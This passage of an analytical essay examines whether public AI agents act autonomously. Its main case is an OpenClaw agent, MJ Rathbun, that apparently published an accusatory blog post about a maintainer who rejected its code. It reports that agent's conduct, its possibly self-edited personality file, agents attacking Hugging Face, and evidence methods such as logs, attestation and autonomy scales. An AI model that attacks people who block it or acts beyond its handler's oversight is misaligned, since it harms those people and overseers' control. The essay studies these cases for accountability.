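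Still, the handler could have said nothing, and instead admitted to publishing text they hadn't read and dismissing the agent's reports. They also didn't explain why they let the agent run for six more days, although people had read Shambaugh's reply more than 150,000 times by 14 February, according to Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code*. Someone who was lying could have invented a more flattering story, although a careful liar would also admit to a lesser fault to hide a worse one.

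### The personality file

The handler also published the agent's SOUL.md. It opens by describing the agent as important and adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" It then calls for strong opinions and for pushing back against any human or AI that tries to bully the agent. It also calls for some restraint, including a preference for charm over cruelty and a single "real rule" that begins with not being an asshole.

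Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt to get around its safety training, but this was a page of plain English. The file makes the claim that nobody ordered the attack more believable, since a handler who wanted attacks could easily have asked for them there. But the handler chose what to publish, and Shambaugh accepts that the file could have been invented. A copy on the agent's blog matched apart from several missing lines at the end, but this is weak evidence that the file is real, because the handler could post to that blog.

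Parts of the file are more strongly worded versions of OpenClaw's standard text, which asks an agent to "have opinions" and be resourceful before asking for help. The standard text also invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, so either the handler or the agent could have made the changes. Shambaugh allows for both possibilities in the scenario he considers 75% likely. The article was a predictable result of negligence if the handler made the changes, whereas edits by the agent would mean its character had drifted without anybody choosing the result.

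The handler could not say when two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", had entered the file, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Yet these two lines show some of the clearest signs of human writing. The free speech line contains the misspelling "ammendment", and Shambaugh singles it out as sounding human. The handler's statement has similar mistakes, such as "engagment". "Don't stand down" is also the only instruction with curly apostrophes in the copy Shambaugh reproduces. He applied the apostrophe test only to the blog posts, but here it suggests that the handler wrote the line.

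Neither sign is proof. Ayrey attributed Truth Terminal's typo to a model copying the errors it reads, and an agent could have copied a line with curly apostrophes from a web page. But the file also instructed the agent to tell its user about any change. If the agent added those lines itself, either it ignored that instruction or it told its handler, who forgot.

### Whether a combative agent acts on its own

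If the statement is true in every detail, the model chose the target, the argument and the words. The handler had asked it to post often about its dealings with people on GitHub, which gave it a reason to write about the rejection, and had given it a place to publish. The SOUL.md file, whoever made it harsher, gave the model a way to see a routine rejection as bullying. Together, these conditions made an angry post about Shambaugh fairly likely, even if nobody ordered an attack.

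The handler's reply "You respond, dont ask me" shows that the agent was bringing other people's comments to its handler, who could then have approved or vetoed its responses. The handler told the agent to decide for itself instead, so the agent, like Auto-GPT's agents, was following an order when it acted without asking.

If the handler is telling the truth, it is fair to say that the agent attacked Shambaugh without being told to, but much less fair to say that the attack came from the agent alone. Several of Shambaugh's readers made this point with analogies to weapons. One, Criticas, compared the handler to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it.

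How much the file contributed is harder to judge. Before he saw it, Shambaugh had suggested that even the standard lines about opinions and resourcefulness might lead an agent to write a post like this. Researchers could test that by giving the same model the same rejection many times, with the standard file and with the sharpened one, and counting the attacks, but they would first need to know which of the handler's several models wrote the article. Rathbun isn't the only agent to have reacted this way. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another that wrote angry posts after volunteers shut it out.

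### Objections from readers

Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous "unless we see the prompt". The handler later released the file, but this only partly answers him because the file doesn't include the messages that went with it. The AI Incident Database cautiously included "allegedly" in the title of its entry, *AI Coding Agent 'MJ Rathbun' Allegedly Published Personalized Accusatory Blog Post* (2026). Shambaugh, however, states in the summary at the top of each of his posts that the agent wrote and published the article "autonomously", even in the last post, where he gives a one-in-four chance that it didn't.

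Some readers suspected role-play. One commenter, Évelyne, found the article too different in tone from the agent's other posts, and thought that a person who identified with the character had taken the rejection personally and prompted the agent to reply. She had never seen Claude Opus sustain a story that well. Another, Kiloku, argued that the article was a generic denunciation with Shambaugh's details filled in, and took no great ability to write. If so, it is more plausible that the model wrote it unaided, but a handler upset by the rejection could still have prompted it with one short message during the 59 hours.

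Shambaugh's main reply was that whether a person ordered the article matters less than people think. If someone did, anyone can now harass a stranger easily and without leaving a trace. If nobody did, software attacked a human who stood in its way. He considers both alarming, and he points out that if an agent can drift into such behaviour, somebody could easily produce it on purpose.

A reader using the name ag disagreed, thinking it far more likely that a person wanted to punish Shambaugh and frighten other maintainers. The reader argued that failing to distinguish this from an agent acting on its own lets people pass off deliberate harm as an innocent malfunction. Shambaugh is right that the damage to him was the same either way. But he also presents the case as a first example of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild", meaning an AI that pursues aims its makers and users didn't intend.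 That description holds only if the handler didn't ask for the attack.

Whether the handler ordered the article matters less for the remedies. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their handlers, and make the handlers legally responsible for them. Those rules would apply either way. A commenter named Curtis, who was promoting his own agent program, proposed requiring a person to approve every important action. Under such a system, the article would have stayed a draft until the handler approved it, and the handler could not have used "I did not review the blog post" as an excuse.

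## What each kind of outside evidence can show

Shambaugh weighed many clues about MJ Rathbun, and some counted for much more than others. A clue's weight depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. The likelihood ratio is one of these probabilities divided by the other, and multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the clue looks striking.

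### One typo in a thousand posts

The misspelled post that sent GOAT's price down in October 2024 is a good example. Nobody has measured the error rates needed for the calculation, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose a model makes a typo in 0.2% of its posts and a person in 2%. If a trader picks one post at random and finds a typo, the likelihood ratio is 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10, which raises even odds to a 91% chance that a person typed the post.

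But the traders reacted to a misspelling that people noticed after four months of posting, not to a post picked at random. If the account had published 1,000 posts by then, the probability of at least one typo would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, for a model and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 100%, for a person. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.16, which raises the probability of a human author from 50% to about 54%.

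The traders would have learned far more by counting the posts with misspellings. At these rates, a model would misspell something in about two of the 1,000 posts and a person in about twenty. The chance of exactly one such post is 27% for a model and about three in a hundred million for a person, so an account with only one would almost certainly be the model's. If the typo that seemed to expose Ayrey really was the only one, it could have helped to clear him.

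This calculation depends on the error rates. If the model copied the spelling of the posts it read, as Ayrey said, it might make as many typos as a person, and then no number of typos would favour either explanation. The calculation also covers only who typed the words, not who approved them.

### Seven kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Control points it bears on | How someone can fake it | A case |
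|---|---|---|---|
| The handler's word | All seven | Lie, or answer a narrower question than the public asked | Ayrey denied typing Truth Terminal's posts without mentioning that he chose among drafts |
| Published logs | Goal, prompt, approval; selection if the log includes rejected drafts | Edit the log or publish only the best run | ChaosGPT's handler made and uploaded the only recordings |
| Writing style | Custody, if a person used it to type posts | Paste in a chatbot's text, or train a model on one's own messages | Traders took Truth Terminal's typo for a human's |
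| Timing | Approval, and prompting while the agent runs | Put human-written posts on a timer | Li's method would class such an account on Moltbook as autonomous |
| Custody of accounts and money | Custody, shutdown | Keep a secret copy of the password or key | Ayrey managed the wallet that people called Truth Terminal's |
| Code with attestation | Prompt, selection, approval, custody | Seal a dishonest program in genuine hardware | TEE_HEE's followers had to read its code, or trust someone who had |
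| Records from inside | All seven, for the period they cover | Delete, forge or leak selectively | Prosecutors described Nate's hidden automation rate |

A handler's denial is very weak evidence, because a handler who had typed the posts would usually deny it too. Admissions are stronger evidence when they go against the handler's interests. Ayrey said he trimmed a stray word from the bitcoin address and had no obvious reason to make this up, so outsiders can be fairly sure that he edited that post.

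A log gains value when somebody else recorded the same events, as Twitter's timestamps did for two of ChaosGPT's tweets.

*Behind the Prompt* gives a general reason why style can't show who directed a post. A handler can tell an agent to write on a certain topic, in the style of a certain community, at around a certain time. The paper conjectures, without proving it, that for any post an agent made unprompted, some private instruction could have produced an identical one. This is hard to doubt, since a prompt can dictate the text.

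Timing can occasionally provide stronger evidence. If an earthquake strikes at 14:00:00 and an agent comments on it at 14:00:03, the agent probably reacted without a new instruction, because no handler could have read the news and sent one in three seconds. *Behind the Prompt* calls such evidence one-directional, because a comment that arrives an hour later could come from a person or from an agent that wakes every hour. Even the fast comment doesn't reveal the standing prompt, in which the handler might have told the agent weeks earlier to comment on every earthquake.

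A handler can prove that they control an account by posting an agreed phrase from it, as Shambaugh asked Rathbun's handler to do, but they can't prove in the same way that they didn't keep a copy of a password.

Reading an agent's code can show whether it has an approval step, but not how often or how carefully anyone used that step. Similarly, Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as an easy first check but reject it as a full measure of autonomy because it doesn't capture how users and agents interact.

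Records from inside can fill this gap. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines what an investigator could recover from the files of an OpenClaw agent. The session record keeps the user's requests, the model's reasoning, and its commands and their results in sequence, so an investigator can often trace an action back to whatever set it off. The paper sorts actions into four classes:

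- directly instructed by the user
- derived by interpretation from an ambiguous instruction
- initiated by the agent
- indeterminate

If Rathbun's handler told the truth, the article about Shambaugh probably belongs in the class of interpreted instructions, because it followed from the standing order to blog often. Neither "autonomous" nor "ordered" describes such an article well. According to the paper, even a complete set of inputs can't guarantee a single explanation, because a language model's choices are partly random.

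Such files normally sit on the handler's computer, where the handler can edit them. Courts and investigators can obtain a company's records without its cooperation, which makes forgery riskier, but the public usually hears only part of what they find. In April 2025, for example, the public learned the prosecutors' version of the Nate case.

### Whether anyone could have stepped in

A single detected intervention proves that a human took part. When an intruder used aixbt's dashboard to make it pay out funds, followers learned within a day that a person with access to the dashboard could direct the agent. Unaided posts, however many, can't prove that no human could have intervened, because handlers can have a control without using it.

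Better access to the records would not remove this asymmetry. Suppose an auditor receives complete and honest logs for 300 randomly chosen posts and finds no intervention in any of them. If the handler had intervened in 1% of all posts, the chance of finding none in the sample would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the auditor can reasonably conclude that the handler seldom intervened. But the logs record only what the handler did, so they cannot show that nobody could have intervened.

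A discovered intervention shows only that a person steered the agent at one control point on one occasion. People also tend to conclude too much from this kind of evidence. For example, Ayrey's edit to the bitcoin address doesn't mean that he wrote the jokes.

The builders of sealed agents reply that hardware can supply the missing proof. Their argument is good as far as custody goes. Of the seven kinds of evidence, only attestation bears directly on what a handler was able to do, as TEE_HEE's did for its first seven days.

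The handler of a sealed agent writes its prompt before launch and can also influence what it reads afterward. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report from a particular website. Trusted hardware can guarantee that the report came from that site, but not that it is accurate. Similarly, a certificate could confirm that a sealed agent read the replies to its posts on X, even if the handler had written half of them from an anonymous account.

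Proofs attached to each reply have a related weakness. Grigor and colleagues' method lets handlers hide their prompts from the people checking the proofs. Unless the agent's published identity document also fixes the prompt, a handler could instruct the model to repeat a sentence word for word, and the proof would correctly show that the model produced the sentence even though the handler wrote it.

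Neither method prevents the handler from cutting the power or the internet connection. Sealed hardware can therefore at best support the claim that no human could have written or chosen a post, but not that no human could have stopped it.

### Levels of autonomy

Unlike Truth Terminal's followers, researchers who grade autonomy mostly want to know how much supervision a design requires, so that they can judge its risks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way of measuring autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks, existing scales rely on the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

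Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. To show that one agent could operate at any of them, they imagine giving it the same request at each level, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request |
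| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for advice; the user can comment but not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs a password or a sign-off, or can't continue |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the report; the user can watch and switch it off |

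The scale shows that human approval alone doesn't establish how independently a public agent acts. At Level 1 the agent needs the user's approval before carrying out any of its suggestions, while at Level 4 it asks only about consequential steps. A handler at either level could truthfully say that a human approves the agent's actions. At Level 5 the user still has an off-switch, so even that level falls short of the strongest public claims of autonomy.

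To check a developer's claim about an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which measures the least help the agent needs to do the job. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as Level 5. If it doesn't, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds.

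We would learn little about Truth Terminal this way. A model needs no help to write odd posts, so it would score at Level 5 on that task even if Ayrey had picked every post that followers saw. The same proposal includes certificates from an independent body, such as a government institute, stating that an agent operates at a given level "and no higher". Regulators worried about unsupervised software would want this upper limit, but followers of a supposedly independent agent would want proof that it operates at a given level or above.

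*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used products. It put chat assistants at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites for the user, at Levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at Levels 1 and 2 while people set up agents on them, and often at Levels 3 to 5 once the agents were running. A single product can range from Level 1 in ordinary chat to Level 5 on a long research task. *Defining AI Agents*, by contrast, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two sources probably define full autonomy differently, since a person still gives a Level 5 browser agent its task.

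The Index relies on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and its researchers did not run experiments on the agents. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but developers of only four products sent substantive comments. The grades are therefore a careful summary of what developers say about their own products.

The Index is most useful for showing what developers don't disclose. It found that 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions, and 20 documented a way to pause or stop it. Another four ran on their own with no documented way to stop them. Seven published stable technical identifiers that let a website recognise the agent, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser or home connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed each web request cryptographically,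 so that a website could check where it came from. The signature identifies the product but doesn't show how closely the user was supervising it.

### What the developer's own logs can measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reports how people used its agents. For Claude Code, it timed each turn from when the agent started working until the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

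Turn length grew smoothly across new model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain the growth and thinks users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work. The company calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, a handler who has turned approval off may still be supervising the agent closely, as Ayrey said he did by monitoring Truth Terminal in real time.

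In Anthropic's sample of actions by other companies' agents, a human seemed to be involved in 73% of cases. This share also varied with difficulty, from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Claude rated the autonomy of these actions on a scale of 1 to 10. Cryptocurrency trading for profit averaged 7.7, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real.

An outsider could repeat almost none of this, because turn lengths, approvals and interruptions exist only in the developer's records. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, which no outside researcher could collect. Even Anthropic can't reliably link the separate requests from another company's agent into one session. Outsiders can read a product's documentation, analyse the times of public posts or, if the developer gives them a working copy, run an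 assisted evaluation. For a single public agent, the most useful figures, such as the number of drafts behind each post, are in the handler's logs, if they exist.

### Questions for a handler

Someone who wants to know how far a public agent acts on its own could ask its handler:

1. Who wrote the agent's goal and standing instructions, and can you publish every dated version?
2. Which texts did you train the model on?
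3. How many drafts does the model write for each post that appears, and who or what chooses among them?
4. Which posts and payments wait for a person's approval, and how many has that person refused?
5. Who has ever had the passwords and private keys, including the password to the email account that can reset the others?
6. Which posts have you written, edited or deleted yourself?
7. Who can stop the agent, including the companies that supply its model and server?
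8. Who else has a record of this that you could not have changed?

Ayrey's statement that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" answers part of question 6 and none of the others. Dates and numbers are more useful than general assurances because a later leak or court case could contradict them. A handler's claim to read five drafts per post, for example, is easier to disprove than a claim to be "hands-off." A handler who refuses to answer isn't necessarily being deceptive, since logs can contain other people's messages and a published prompt can help strangers manipulate the agent.

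### If an agent may have gone rogue

These questions become urgent when an agent causes harm, possibly against its handler's wishes. There may be no known handler to ask. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control over AI from public sources, draws on expert interviews. It finds that agent traffic is structurally hard to distinguish from ordinary automation or human activity, and harder still when developers design agents to blend in.

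*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the evidence is usually split. The service under attack sees the accounts and network traffic, but not which company's model is behind them or which customer is using it. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face contained the attack and began reconstructing what the agents had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. Nobody established where the attack came from until the two investigations connected.

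If investigators mistake a person's attack for a rogue agent's, they may spend their time examining the model while the attacker escapes blame and opens another account. Researchers may also record the case as evidence of AI behaviour that never happened. If investigators mistake a rogue agent for a person's tool, they may look for a culprit and a motive while the agent keeps running, and they may accuse a merely careless handler of ordering the harm.

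The strength of evidence needed for a decision depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose that suspending an agent needlessly costs its handler $1,000 in lost work, and that leaving a rogue agent running costs other people $49,000. Suspension then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that the agent is rogue exceeds 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 2%. These sums are invented, but a temporary suspension is often cheap and reversible, so weak evidence can justify it. Punishing a handler for ordering an attack needs much stronger evidence, because a wrong accusation is hard to undo.

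GitHub could have suspended MJ Rathbun's account the day the article appeared without deciding who was responsible, because the harm to Shambaugh was the same under all three of his explanations. Shambaugh put the chance that the handler ordered or approved the article at 20%, which would have justified asking for the logs but not a penalty for harassment.
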